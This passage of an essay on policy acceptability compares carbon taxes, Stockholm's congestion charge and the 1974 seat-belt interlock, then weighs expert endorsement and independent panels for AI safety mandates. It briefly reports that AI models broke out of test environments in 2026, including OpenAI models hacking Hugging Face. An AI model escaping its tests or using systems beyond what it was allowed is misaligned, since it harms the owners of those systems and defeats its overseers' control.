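Price does less to explain why the same person favours one expensive policy and opposes another. *Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 40,000 people in 20 countries on three policies: a ban on combustion-engine cars, a public programme of green infrastructure, and a carbon tax with the proceeds returned in cash. In the high-income countries, 58% supported the infrastructure, 43% the ban and 37% the tax. Large majorities in every country agreed that climate change was an important problem, so a lack of concern can't explain the difference.

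Beliefs about the policies themselves explained much more. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in support went with each belief:

| Belief | Share of the variation in support |
|---|---|
| The policy would reduce emissions or pollution | 24% |
| My own household would lose | 15% |
| People on low incomes would lose | 8% |
| Climate change is worrying | 4% |
| The government is trustworthy | Less than 2% |

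These are correlations, and people who dislike a tax may persuade themselves afterwards that it wouldn't work. To check for this, the researchers surveyed a further 1,000 Americans and paid some of them for accurate answers. The correlations hardly changed. That makes it less likely that people were knowingly making excuses, but they could still sincerely believe something convenient. The correlation between calling a policy fair and supporting it was 0.89, so high that the two questions may have measured almost the same thing.

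An experiment in the same survey gives better evidence about cause. One group watched a short video about the effects of climate change in their own country, a second watched a five-minute video explaining how the three policies work and who would gain or lose, a third watched both, and a control group watched neither. The policy video raised support for the carbon tax in every country except Mexico, by about 27% of its starting level on average. An increase of that size would take support from 37% to about 47%. The share who thought poorer people would gain from the tax rose from 30% to 47%. The climate video made people more willing to sign a petition and give money but barely changed their views on the policies.

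If opinion about AI works the same way, warnings of catastrophe will gather signatures more easily than they build support for compulsory audits. Advocates would do better to explain what an auditor looks for, what happens when the auditor finds it, and who pays. The effect would probably be smaller in a real campaign, because these respondents answered soon after watching and heard no reply from an opponent.

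### Giving the money back

Economists often recommend returning carbon tax revenue to the public, which should ease worries about fairness and household budgets. Canada and Switzerland have tried this, but Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) found that the rebates did little to increase public support in either country.

In 2019, Canada's federal government began charging for carbon in provinces without an adequate scheme of their own. It returned the money through income tax credits, and about 80% of households received more than they paid. Mildenberger and his co-authors surveyed the same Canadians up to five times between February 2019 and May 2020. Support barely moved in Ontario and rose by five points in Saskatchewan, but only to 32%. Just after the first rebates arrived, 55% of people in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan knew that they had received one. On average, people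 in Ontario estimated the rebate at C$149 when it was C$217, and people in Saskatchewan estimated C$268 when it was C$444.

To test whether ignorance of the rebate was the problem, the researchers showed half of a group of 605 people a mock-up of their own tax return with the true amount on it. Support for the carbon charge didn't change. People who saw the real figure became more likely to think they were losing money overall, mainly among Conservative voters. Party loyalty seems to have influenced opinion more than the rebate figure did. In Ontario, 75% of Liberal supporters favoured carbon pricing at the end of the study, compared with 32% of Conservatives.

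Swiss residents had been receiving a rebate from the country's carbon tax for more than a decade, as a discount of about five francs a month on their health insurance. Only 12% of the 1,050 people surveyed knew that the money went back to the public. Researchers asked half of the sample to fetch their insurance form and then showed them where the discount appeared. This modestly raised support for the existing tax but not for a higher one, and Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that included a higher tax in 2021.

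Canada later made its rebate easier to notice by paying it directly every quarter, but this didn't save the consumer carbon charge. The Conservative opposition promised to "axe the tax", and in March 2025 Mark Carney, the new leader of the Liberal Party, which had introduced the charge, cut it to zero from April 1, shortly before an election. High inflation had made any charge on fuel harder to defend, so this was not a clean test of rebates. But Carney kept the separate carbon price on large industrial emitters. Consumers presumably pay some of that too, through the prices of goods, but it doesn't appear on a fuel bill. An AI safety mandate would resemble the industrial price more than the consumer charge.

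### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm's congestion charge was just as visible and at first about as unpopular, but most of the city came to support it. The charge had little legitimacy at the start. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, recounts that the city's Social Democratic mayor promised before the 2002 election that there would be no road tolls in the next term. The national Social Democrats then needed the Green Party's support to govern, and they agreed to its demand for a full-scale trial in return.

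Opponents called for a referendum, confident they would win. The Social Democrats quietly welcomed the idea, because voters could then reject the charge without rejecting the party. The vote would take place in September 2006, after the trial.

The trial began in January 2006 and lasted seven months. Drivers paid the equivalent of €1 to €2, depending on the hour, each time they crossed into or out of the inner city on a weekday, up to €6 a day. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%, and congestion fell by 30% to 50%. Newspaper coverage also became more favorable. Before the trial, 39% of articles were negative and 3% were positive, and afterwards 22% were negative and 42% were positive.

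Six surveys asked people how they would vote on the charge. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, gives these results, leaving out people who didn't know:

| Survey | Stage | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Shortly before the trial | 34% |
| 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | Charge in force again | 65% |
| 2010 | Third year of the permanent charge | 67% |
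| 2011 | Fourth year of the permanent charge | 68% |

In the referendum, 53% voted to keep the charge. On the same day, voters elected centre-right parties whose common platform opposed it (ACCESS Magazine, 2016). The parties had also promised to respect the result, and they brought the charge back in August 2007. This is legitimacy in the strict sense, because politicians who had lost the referendum enforced the rule. A deal that put the revenue towards a new bypass helped them. In 2016 the authorities raised the peak charge by 75%, according to ITF, an intergovernmental transport body linked to the OECD.

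One weakness of the settlement was that many commuters who would pay the charge had no binding say in it. Some surrounding municipalities held their own votes, which had no legal force, and adding these to the city's vote gives a majority against the charge. But that total is skewed, because only the surrounding municipalities where polls showed opposition held votes.

Nobody has fully explained why opinion changed. *The Stockholm congestion charging trial 2006*, an early evaluation by Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues, called the visible improvement in travel times pivotal. Eliasson's later analysis of the six surveys provides evidence against the simple explanation that people came to support the charge because they saw it reduce congestion. Belief that it reduced congestion rose a little in 2006, then fell back to about its 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Support more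 than tripled from its lowest point even among people who thought the charge had no effect. Among those who paid it often, support rose from 15% to 53%.

Eliasson suggests several other causes. People tend to prefer whatever arrangement they already have, and they dislike losing a benefit more than they like gaining it. The overcrowded trains and jammed ring roads that opponents had predicted didn't appear. The parties also stopped fighting over the charge. The visible results may have mattered mainly because they changed what newspapers and politicians said, and less because drivers themselves judged that traffic had changed.

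The timing of the vote almost certainly mattered. If Stockholm had voted in 2005, the charge would probably have lost by two to one. Transport & Environment, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, notes in *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* that Edinburgh voted before its charge took effect and clearly rejected it.

### The car that would not start

Experience had the opposite effect in the United States in 1974. American cars already had seat-belt reminders, but drivers defeated them by buckling the belt behind the seat or tying a knot in it. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) responded by requiring an ignition interlock on every new car of the 1974 model year, starting August 15, 1973. The engine would start only if the driver sat down and then pulled out or fastened the belt. A warning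 also sounded if anyone unfastened a belt during the trip.

The seat belt interlock was cheap and protected people in a crash by making them buckle up, but they hated it. Jerry Mashaw, a legal scholar who co-wrote a history of American car safety regulation, says that Congress received more letters complaining about the interlock than about President Nixon's "Saturday Night Massacre", the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Within months, people were selling ways around the interlock. An NHTSA official replied to a congressman about a man who had received a commercial offer for a device to defeat it (Schneider 1974, *FMVSS Interpretation*).

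Congress banned the requirement on October 27, 1974, just over 14 months after it took effect, and limited belt buzzers to eight seconds. Owners still had cars built with the device. When a senator asked that November about disconnecting it, NHTSA replied that its rules covered only what manufacturers installed at the factory.

The backlash against the seat belt interlock long outlasted the device. The U.S. Code (2009) barred regulators from even letting manufacturers use an interlock to meet a safety standard. Congress relaxed that restriction in 2012, but the current U.S. Code still forbids regulators to require one. The goal of getting people to wear belts fared better than the interlock. New York made wearing them compulsory in 1984, and nearly every other state followed.

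Better preparation might have helped. According to the blog Automobile and American Life (2026), the National Academies' account attributes part of the public's disenchantment to the fast introduction and the lack of extensive field trials. Stockholm's trial gave opponents a date on which they could end the charge, while American drivers had to write to Congress.

### Which conditions hold up?

Four conditions come up repeatedly in this research: people believe the rule works, they think the burden is fair, the rule intrudes little on daily life, and they notice some benefit. The three cases meet these conditions to different degrees.

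| | Canada's consumer carbon charge | Stockholm's congestion charge | Seat-belt interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Believed to work** | Probably by a majority | By many, with little lasting change | Unclear |
| **Fair burden** | Yes on paper, but many felt they lost | Broadly; studies found no extra burden on the poor | Yes, the same for every new car |
| **Unobtrusive** | No, it raised fuel prices | No, drivers paid at each crossing | No, it acted at every start |
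| **Noticed benefit** | Little; many overlooked or underestimated the rebate | Yes, less traffic at once | Hardly any, except in a crash |
| **Outcome** | Ended after six years | Kept and later raised | Banned after 14 months |

The only condition that clearly separates Stockholm from the two failures is that people noticed a benefit. Three cases can't prove much, especially since Stockholm is famous because it succeeded. Its good public transport, the fixed end to the trial and the promised vote may also have helped. But the failure of Canada's rebate is consistent with the idea that people need to notice the benefit, because they gained money and often didn't know it.

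Belief that a rule works helps predict who supports it at any one time, but it explains much less about how public opinion changed in Stockholm. Although most people in the high-income countries expected carbon taxes to reduce pollution, only a minority supported them.

A fair distribution of costs didn't save the interlock, and in Canada it didn't convince even the people who gained from it. Fairness probably matters most when people can see it without a calculation. They would see it more easily in a charge that only the largest AI companies pay than in a tax with a rebate.

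Stockholm's congestion charge shows that people can accept an intrusive rule, but drivers there could travel at another hour, take a train or use a bypass that was free at the time. Drivers with the ignition interlock could only obey it or sabotage it. In the 20-country survey, people with public transport nearby were also more supportive of climate policies. People's ability to adapt to a rule may therefore matter more than whether the rule is visible.

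### Rules that companies pay for

AI developers would be the first to pay for a safety mandate, which should make it easier to accept than a fuel charge, but the public could still turn against it. The seat-belt interlock was also legally a duty on car manufacturers, and drivers turned against it because they had to deal with it whenever they started their cars.

By that standard, audits and security standards are the safest measures politically, because users would notice them only if prices rose. A delayed release is somewhat riskier, but people rarely miss a product they have never used. Eliasson's point about losses suggests that they would mind much more if a regulator shut down a model they already relied on. A compulsory safeguard that kept refusing harmless requests would be the closest thing to an interlock. It might cost the developer little but damage public support more than an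 expensive audit would.

Stockholm's experience is harder to apply to the benefits of AI safety rules, because residents there noticed emptier streets within days, while a catastrophe prevented by an audit is invisible. None of the experiments described here tested how people value preventing a disaster, so what follows is inference.

A trial period would not solve this by itself. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 1% a year and compulsory audits would halve it. The chance of two years passing without a disaster would then be about 98% with no audits and 99% with them. Voters who saw no disaster during a two-year trial would learn almost nothing about whether the audits had worked.

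A trial could still measure smaller things, such as how many dangerous faults auditors found and developers repaired before release. Regulators could publish enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the faults were serious, and record how long each review delayed a product and what it cost. Opponents of a mandate will predict lost jobs, stalled research and a Chinese lead in AI, and some of those predictions will be specific enough to check. Stockholm's experience suggests that support can grow when the harms people feared don't occur, even if people remain unsure about the benefits. If the harms do occur, legislators can let a trial with an end date lapse without banning the whole approach for fifty years.

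Legislators would also face the risk of losing public support before the trial starts. Support in Stockholm fell by nine points between 2004 and 2005, as the charge approached but before people had experienced its effects. The large majorities for AI safety rules come from a similarly early stage, when few people have seen a detailed bill or an estimate of its cost. Support would probably fall somewhat once they do, and a vote held then would come when support is lowest.

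## Does expert endorsement win support?

Research on climate change and COVID-19 suggests that expert endorsement wins much less support for a policy than public trust in experts would lead one to expect. Americans trust independent experts to govern AI more than they trust companies, federal agencies or elected officials, so endorsement might still help a mandate keep support once people see a detailed bill and its costs. However, AI experts disagree with one another.

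### A shortcut and a gateway

Few people have the time or training to judge a security standard for AI models, but most have some opinion of whoever recommends it, so an endorsement can work as a shortcut. Heinzel and Liese (2021), in *Expert authority and support for COVID-19 measures in Germany and the UK*, call this a source heuristic, meaning that people judge a claim by who made it rather than by its content. In their example, someone who reads that the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends face masks can rely on what they know about masks, their opinion of the WHO, or both.

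People can also learn from an endorsement what experts in general think. The "gateway belief" model starts from the observation that people often underestimate how much scientists agree. According to the model, correcting that mistake changes what people believe about the problem and how much they worry about it, and those changes raise support for action. The psychologist Sander van der Linden, who helped develop the model, told PsyPost that the changed beliefs "in turn predict support for societal action". That is a weaker claim than saying they cause support, and the difference matters in the experiments.

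The two routes probably overlap. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), which reports an experiment with 2,545 Americans, proposes that people who hear about a consensus also learn about the scientists, including how credible they are.

### Telling people that scientists agree

Većkalov and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of the gateway idea outside the United States, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. They recruited 10,527 people online and split them into three groups. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Another read this and also that 88% agree climate change is a crisis. A control group read neither. Beforehand, participants had underestimated the agreement on human-caused climate change, putting it at about 85% on average.

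The table shows how the 97% message alone changed people's answers. The last column converts each effect into a percentile rank, assuming answers follow a bell curve. With no effect, the average reader of the message would rank at the 50th percentile.

| Outcome | Effect, in standard deviations | Rank of the average reader among 100 people in the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68th |
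| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54th |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52nd |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52nd |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51st |

People's beliefs about the cause changed roughly a fifth as much as their estimates did, and their support for action changed roughly a fifth as much as those beliefs. The resulting effect on support was too small to distinguish from zero, and adding the 88% figure did not change it.

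People learned something from the message and were not just repeating a number they had read a minute earlier. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* treats every answer at or near 97% as repetition and still finds that the message improved people's estimates. But what they learned barely affected their views on policy.

The experiment may understate what such messages can do. Participants were young, two thirds had a degree, and many already accepted the science, which left less room for change. They also saw the message only once. Većkalov and colleagues did not measure all of these beliefs beforehand, so they could not test the gateway model's full chain of effects. Some studies, mostly American, have found that consensus messages raise support. The results on polarisation were more encouraging. People on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates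 more than others did, because they had started further from the truth.

The weak effect on policy support fits what Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found in 20 countries, where worry about climate change explained far less of the variation in support than the belief that a policy would work. People can learn that experts agree about a danger without learning whether a carbon tax reduces emissions or who pays for it. Similarly, telling people that most experts think AI could be catastrophic doesn't tell them whether an AI mandate would work or who would pay for it. If it were true that most experts think audits catch dangerous faults, that would be a more useful message.

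### Naming who recommends a rule

Heinzel and Liese directly tested whether expert endorsement raises support for a policy that was placing a heavy burden on people. In May 2020, YouGov asked about 2,000 people in Germany and about 2,000 in the United Kingdom how strongly they supported suspending mass meetings, closing workplaces and schools, and cutting public transport. The control group read only that "it is recommended" that the government take these measures. The others read that a particular institution recommended them: the national health ministry, a public health institute, a leading university, or the WHO.

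On average, naming the institution did not raise support. In Britain, naming Oxford University slightly lowered it.

The average combined opposite effects among people who rated the WHO's expertise differently. About a quarter rated it very highly, and they supported the measures more when they read that the WHO had recommended them. Another quarter or so rated it low, and the recommendation made them support the measures less. It had no detectable effect on everyone in between. British supporters of left-leaning parties generally rated the institutions' expertise higher than supporters of right-leaning parties did, so an endorsement could divide people along party lines even when its content isn't partisan.

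The experiment did not randomise people's opinions of the institutions, and someone who hated lockdowns may have rated the WHO lower for recommending them. The measured average effect may also be too small, because "It is recommended" already implies a qualified source, and by May 2020 people had been listening to health experts for weeks. Still, these were some of the world's best-known health institutions during a health emergency, so AI researchers should not expect their endorsements to win much more support.

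### What moves people on AI

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (*Science Communication*, 2026) reports two experiments that are the closest equivalent for AI. Reading that scientists agreed made people more aware of the agreement, which made them more favourable towards AI and more hopeful about it. These changes in turn made them more supportive of AI research and more willing to raise awareness of it. The effect came more through beliefs among people who doubted that scientists work well together, and more through hope among people who were confident that they do.

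None of this concerns regulation. If anything, the finding is more useful to opponents of a mandate, who could tell voters that scientists agree on AI's benefits and that a delay would postpone them.

Warnings are less persuasive, at least when they are about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while inequality, mental health and existential risk (the risk of human extinction) did badly. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second-last in most demographic groups. On jobs and children, messages that described a risk also worked better than messages that appealed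 to consensus.

This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that the extinction messages failed. Even if all 18 messages would have persuaded someone to sign a petition, one would still have come last. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, and one odd message about an AI therapist lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaigning organisations and had argued before the test that extinction is the wrong message. But they also cite evidence from outside the survey. In 2023, a statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, received worldwide coverage, but few people searched for "AI extinction" afterwards. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news reports linked chatbots to teenage suicides.

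Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests how much difference it can make when AI models break out of test environments and into real computer systems. Engagious, a research firm, played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The test took place in October 2025, nine months before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out in this way. Engagious named no client when it published the findings, but it was plainly looking for a script that would build support for guardrails.

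In July 2026, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the hack, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risk no longer sounded like scaremongering.

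This wasn't a controlled comparison, since Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, and it gives no figures. Even so, the result is plausible, because an account of something that happened can persuade listeners who don't trust the person warning them. In the July groups, participants also supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If the wider public is similar, experts may be working hard to convince people of a danger they don't have to worry about to support the policies.

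### September 2026

Experts are already making public appeals, before better evidence on messaging is available. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher with three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he wanted the companies to coordinate and suggested that preventing a race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

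Coxon had two complaints, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not accuse either company of faking it, and he thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. The second complaint is about legitimacy, and it would stand even if the companies were very careful.

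Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making systems far more capable than people act as intended. Other senior researchers had already endorsed a milder position. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, along with Amodei, signed a July statement that society might need the option to buy time, according to insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*.

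On September 12, Amodei called for a slower pace. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with him, though it is less clear how much they agreed to. Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, but Musk's entire response was "Dario is right", as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes.

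OpenAI backed the compulsory independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. It was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI did not endorse the whole bill, which would also let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work in an emergency.

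President Trump replied on September 14 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "hoax", and compared it to climate change, which he also calls a hoax. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed that people were too alarmed.

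It is hard to tell how these endorsements affected public opinion. In June, nearly nine in ten Americans already wanted independent reviews of powerful systems, so support had little room to grow. The warnings drew attention to the issue, but Representatives had introduced the FRONTIER Act and a bill requiring a "kill switch" in July, well before Coxon resigned. The sponsors of another bill, announced the day after his resignation, cited the Hugging Face hack.

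### Whose interest does a warning serve?

Trump's question deserves an answer, because an endorsement that hurts the person making it ought to persuade more than one that doesn't. The reasoning is a matter of probability. A warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the speaker would have been less likely to give it if there were no danger:

new odds of danger = old odds × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it isn't)

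Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious, or odds of 1 to 4. With some invented figures, three speakers giving the same warning would have very different effects:

| Speaker | Would warn if the danger is real | Would warn if it isn't | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Executive who loses by warning | 30% | 5% | 60% |
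| Executive who may gain by warning | 30% | 25% | 23% |

The two executives differ only in how likely they would be to warn about a danger that didn't exist, and most of the argument over Amodei's motives is about that probability.

Some critics suspected that the call for a slowdown was self-interested. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, questioned whether it was "purely altruistic", according to The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as 'hoax'*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and warning that its product might take over the world could make the company seem more valuable. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes reactions ranging from "a marketing ploy" to the complaint that pacing is far too little, and quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times on America's "regulatory monopolies". Amodei acknowledges that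 people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or trying to shape rules for its own benefit.

Rules can shut out smaller rivals because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If an audit costs $20 million, a developer with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $50 million spends 40%. The large company might welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule burdens its future competitors much more. A law can reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers or imposing lighter requirements on them. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would scale its requirements to a company's revenue and resources.

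Sacks's and Trump's claims are hard to reconcile, since a rule that bankrupts AI companies is unlikely to enrich them. A better test is whether a company supports the measures that would hurt it most. OpenAI's endorsement is mixed evidence because the company backed audits but not the whole bill. Amodei's record is somewhat better. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators before any law required it, and Mowshowitz notes that Amodei opposes broad preemption, in which a federal law would displace state laws on the same subject. A company that wanted one weak national rule would probably favour broad preemption.

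Individual researchers are easier to believe. Coxon quit the industry while both of his former employers were preparing to sell shares. Hubinger said that his own employer had no plan for the problem he works on, a statement that does not promote the company.

It is unclear whether the public reasons this way. Heinzel and Liese asked people how much special interests influenced each health institution, and the answers did not change the effect of an endorsement. But those institutions were public bodies, and people may be much more suspicious of a company with something to sell. In the Engagious groups, three executives' warnings about their own products did not sway conservatives. Distrust of AI companies is widespread enough that a warning from one may confirm to people that the industry is dangerous without making them trust the rule the company proposes.

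### When the experts disagree

Climate campaigners could say that 97% of scientists agreed with them, but experts on frontier AI have no comparable consensus, and they disagree about more than the size of the risk.

Coxon and Hubinger expect AI systems to surpass people, think nobody yet knows how to control such systems, and take seriously the possibility of human extinction within about a decade. Amodei shares much of this worry but thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments do rather than on chance. He does not want to halt training. In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. He now believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

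Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), reject the choice between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They want institutional reform, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

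Much of this disagreement is about whether AI can cause serious harm before society adopts it. If it can't, there will be time to notice problems and respond, and delaying a model achieves less than preparing hospitals, banks and governments for it. If a model can do serious harm while its developer is still testing it, slow adoption offers little protection. Most of the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, which is evidence for the second possibility, but none came close to a catastrophe.

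An expert endorsement cannot settle the debate over AI safety mandates for the public. Većkalov and colleagues suspected that even 88% agreement among climate experts might be too low to persuade people, because a little visible dissent weakens a consensus message. If campaigners claimed a consensus on AI, opponents could easily find a distinguished critic, since eminent researchers took opposite sides over SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. People could then follow whichever expert their own party trusted, much as their views on lockdowns divided according to their opinion of the WHO.

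Experts who disagree about the danger can still agree about a safety measure. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion and audits would prevent one disaster in ten. An expert who puts the chance of disaster at 10% should value the audits at $100 billion, and one who puts it at 0.1% should value them at $1 billion. If the audits cost $500 million, both should favour them. If a long pause prevented as many disasters but cost $50 billion, only the more worried expert should support it.

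A joint endorsement of audits or incident reports by experts who disagree about extinction risk would therefore be worth more than another warning from experts who agree. It would address the policy itself and be hard to dismiss as one faction's view. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan might well accept such measures, since knowing what goes wrong helps a society become more resilient. But experts arguing in public have little reason to look for common ground, which is one argument for asking them to find it on a formal panel.

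## How can an independent panel make a costly rule more acceptable?

An independent advisory panel is a group of appointed experts who advise government and cannot easily be directed or dismissed by ministers. Unlike the signatories of an open letter, the panel's members have to study a particular proposal together and answer a set question, such as whether compulsory audits of frontier models are worth their cost.

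An independent panel could make a costly rule more acceptable in four ways. It can give legislators new information, hold a government to a promise it will later want to break, take some of the blame for a painful decision, and make the process look fair to people who lose out. Most of the experiments study whether the public sees the process as fair, because surveying voters is much easier than experimenting on legislators.

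### What a legislator learns from a recommendation

Most legislators cannot judge a technical bill themselves, so they follow colleagues who know more. An interview published by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, describes research on legislators who joined a new committee in the middle of a term. Their usual co-sponsors began voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. A panel may therefore need to convince only the few members others follow.

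A panel's recommendation should change a legislator's mind more if the panel rarely recommends bad measures. Suppose a legislator thinks a measure is 40% likely to be worth its cost, and the panel endorses 80% of good measures and 20% of bad ones. Of 100 such measures, 40 are good and the panel endorses 32 of them. The other 60 are bad and it endorses 12. So 32 of the 44 endorsed measures are good, and an endorsement should raise the legislator's belief from 40% to about 73%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which also explains why an executive's warning is stronger evidence when giving it hurts the executive's own interests.

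The table compares that panel with a panel of known enthusiasts for regulation and a panel of known sceptics. The last column assumes that the legislator votes for a measure only if it is more likely than not to be worth its cost. Without advice, this legislator would always vote no and be right 60 times in 100.

| Panel | Endorses good measures | Endorses bad measures | Belief after endorsement | Belief after rejection | Right votes in 100 |
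|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 73% | 14% | 80 |
| Known enthusiasts | 95% | 80% | 44% | 14% | 60 |
| Known sceptics | 40% | 5% | 84% | 30% | 73 |

The enthusiasts approve of nearly everything, so their approval never changes this legislator's vote. The sceptics' approval is the most persuasive, but they also reject 24 of the 40 good measures. A campaigner trying to pass one bill would most want the sceptics' endorsement, but a legislature that must judge many bills would do better with the balanced panel.

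A government that wants a panel mainly to persuade others faces a gamble, because an endorsement persuades less when it is easier to get. Of the 100 measures, the enthusiasts would endorse 86, the balanced panel 44 and the sceptics 19.

*The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) uses a mathematical model to show that, under some conditions, rational politicians do best to listen to advisers who lean the same way they do, even when unbiased advice is just as easy to get. In the example, a legislator who starts out doubtful learns nothing useful from enthusiasts but can learn a lot when a fellow sceptic says yes. If the legislator instead starts at 60% and leans in favour, the enthusiasts become slightly more useful than the sceptics, because their rare rejections would now change the vote.

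*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) argues that in foreign policy, an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to dangers in a way that advice from a neutral one cannot. This matters most to leaders who will have to answer for their mistakes. For an AI mandate, the equivalent would be opponents of earlier AI bills endorsing compulsory audits, or safety campaigners warning against them.

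Calculations like these assume that panel members report what they think, but real advisers care about the decision and can withhold information. In a model by the economists Krishna and Morgan, a single biased expert withholds substantial information from the decision-maker. Consulting a second expert always helps if the two have opposite biases and never helps if they have the same bias. This is a good reason to put people who disagree on the same panel.

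However, *Competence and Advice* (Denisenko, Hafer and Landa, 2024) shows that more competent advisers can give less informative advice. In the model in *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025), a leader can consult a political ally, a better-informed adviser with a stronger bias, or both. The leader sometimes does better by leaving out the ally, because the better-informed adviser is then more truthful. These models are too abstract to settle how many company employees should sit on an AI panel, but they suggest that seating every available expert could be a mistake.

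### Tied hands and shared blame

Governments often have good reasons to adopt a rule but later face strong temptations to drop it. A government might promise in a quiet year that no frontier model will go on sale without a security review. Two years later, an election is near, a popular model is awaiting review, and its developer is threatening to launch abroad. If developers expect the government to give way, they have less reason to prepare for the review.

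A government's promise to uphold a costly rule is easier to believe when the decision is made by people who don't face re-election. Pedersen and Pedersen (2019), in *Citizen Attitudes on Politicians’ Pay*, draw on the political scientist Giandomenico Majone to argue that politicians who limit their own power over a policy protect it from their short-term interests, which can make it more credible and legitimate. A panel that only gives advice limits that power less. It can't stop a minister from waiving the review, but the minister would have to do so against published advice.

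Panels can also take some of the blame for a costly rule. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. One way to avoid blame is to pass a hard decision to someone else. A legislator whose constituents are angry about a delayed product can point to the panel that recommended the delay. Published advice also makes it riskier to do nothing, since a legislator who ignored a warning would have no excuse after an accident.

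Pedersen and Pedersen's own experiment gives reason to doubt that delegation reassures the public much. In December 2017, they surveyed about 2,000 Danes and told most of them that a commission had proposed raising or cutting the pay of members of parliament. Some read that politicians had appointed the commission and that most of its members were former politicians, while others read that it was completely independent and made up of labour market experts. The researchers based both descriptions on the same real commission, which contained mostly former politicians whom the government had also chosen for their expertise.

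On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for a pay rise was 0.25 when the commission sounded political and 0.30 when it sounded independent. Support for a pay cut was 0.68 either way. People also judged the commission's independence by what it recommended. They rated politicians' influence on the "independent" version at an average of 0.56 when it proposed a rise and 0.37 when it proposed a cut.

Politicians' pay is an unusually hard test for an independent panel, because politicians gain directly from a rise. They have less to gain personally from an AI audit, so a panel might reassure people more. But opponents could also describe an AI panel selectively, by mentioning only the members who used to work for Anthropic. If the panel recommended something Anthropic had asked for, many people might decide the company had influenced it, whatever the rules for appointing members.

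### Where people want experts

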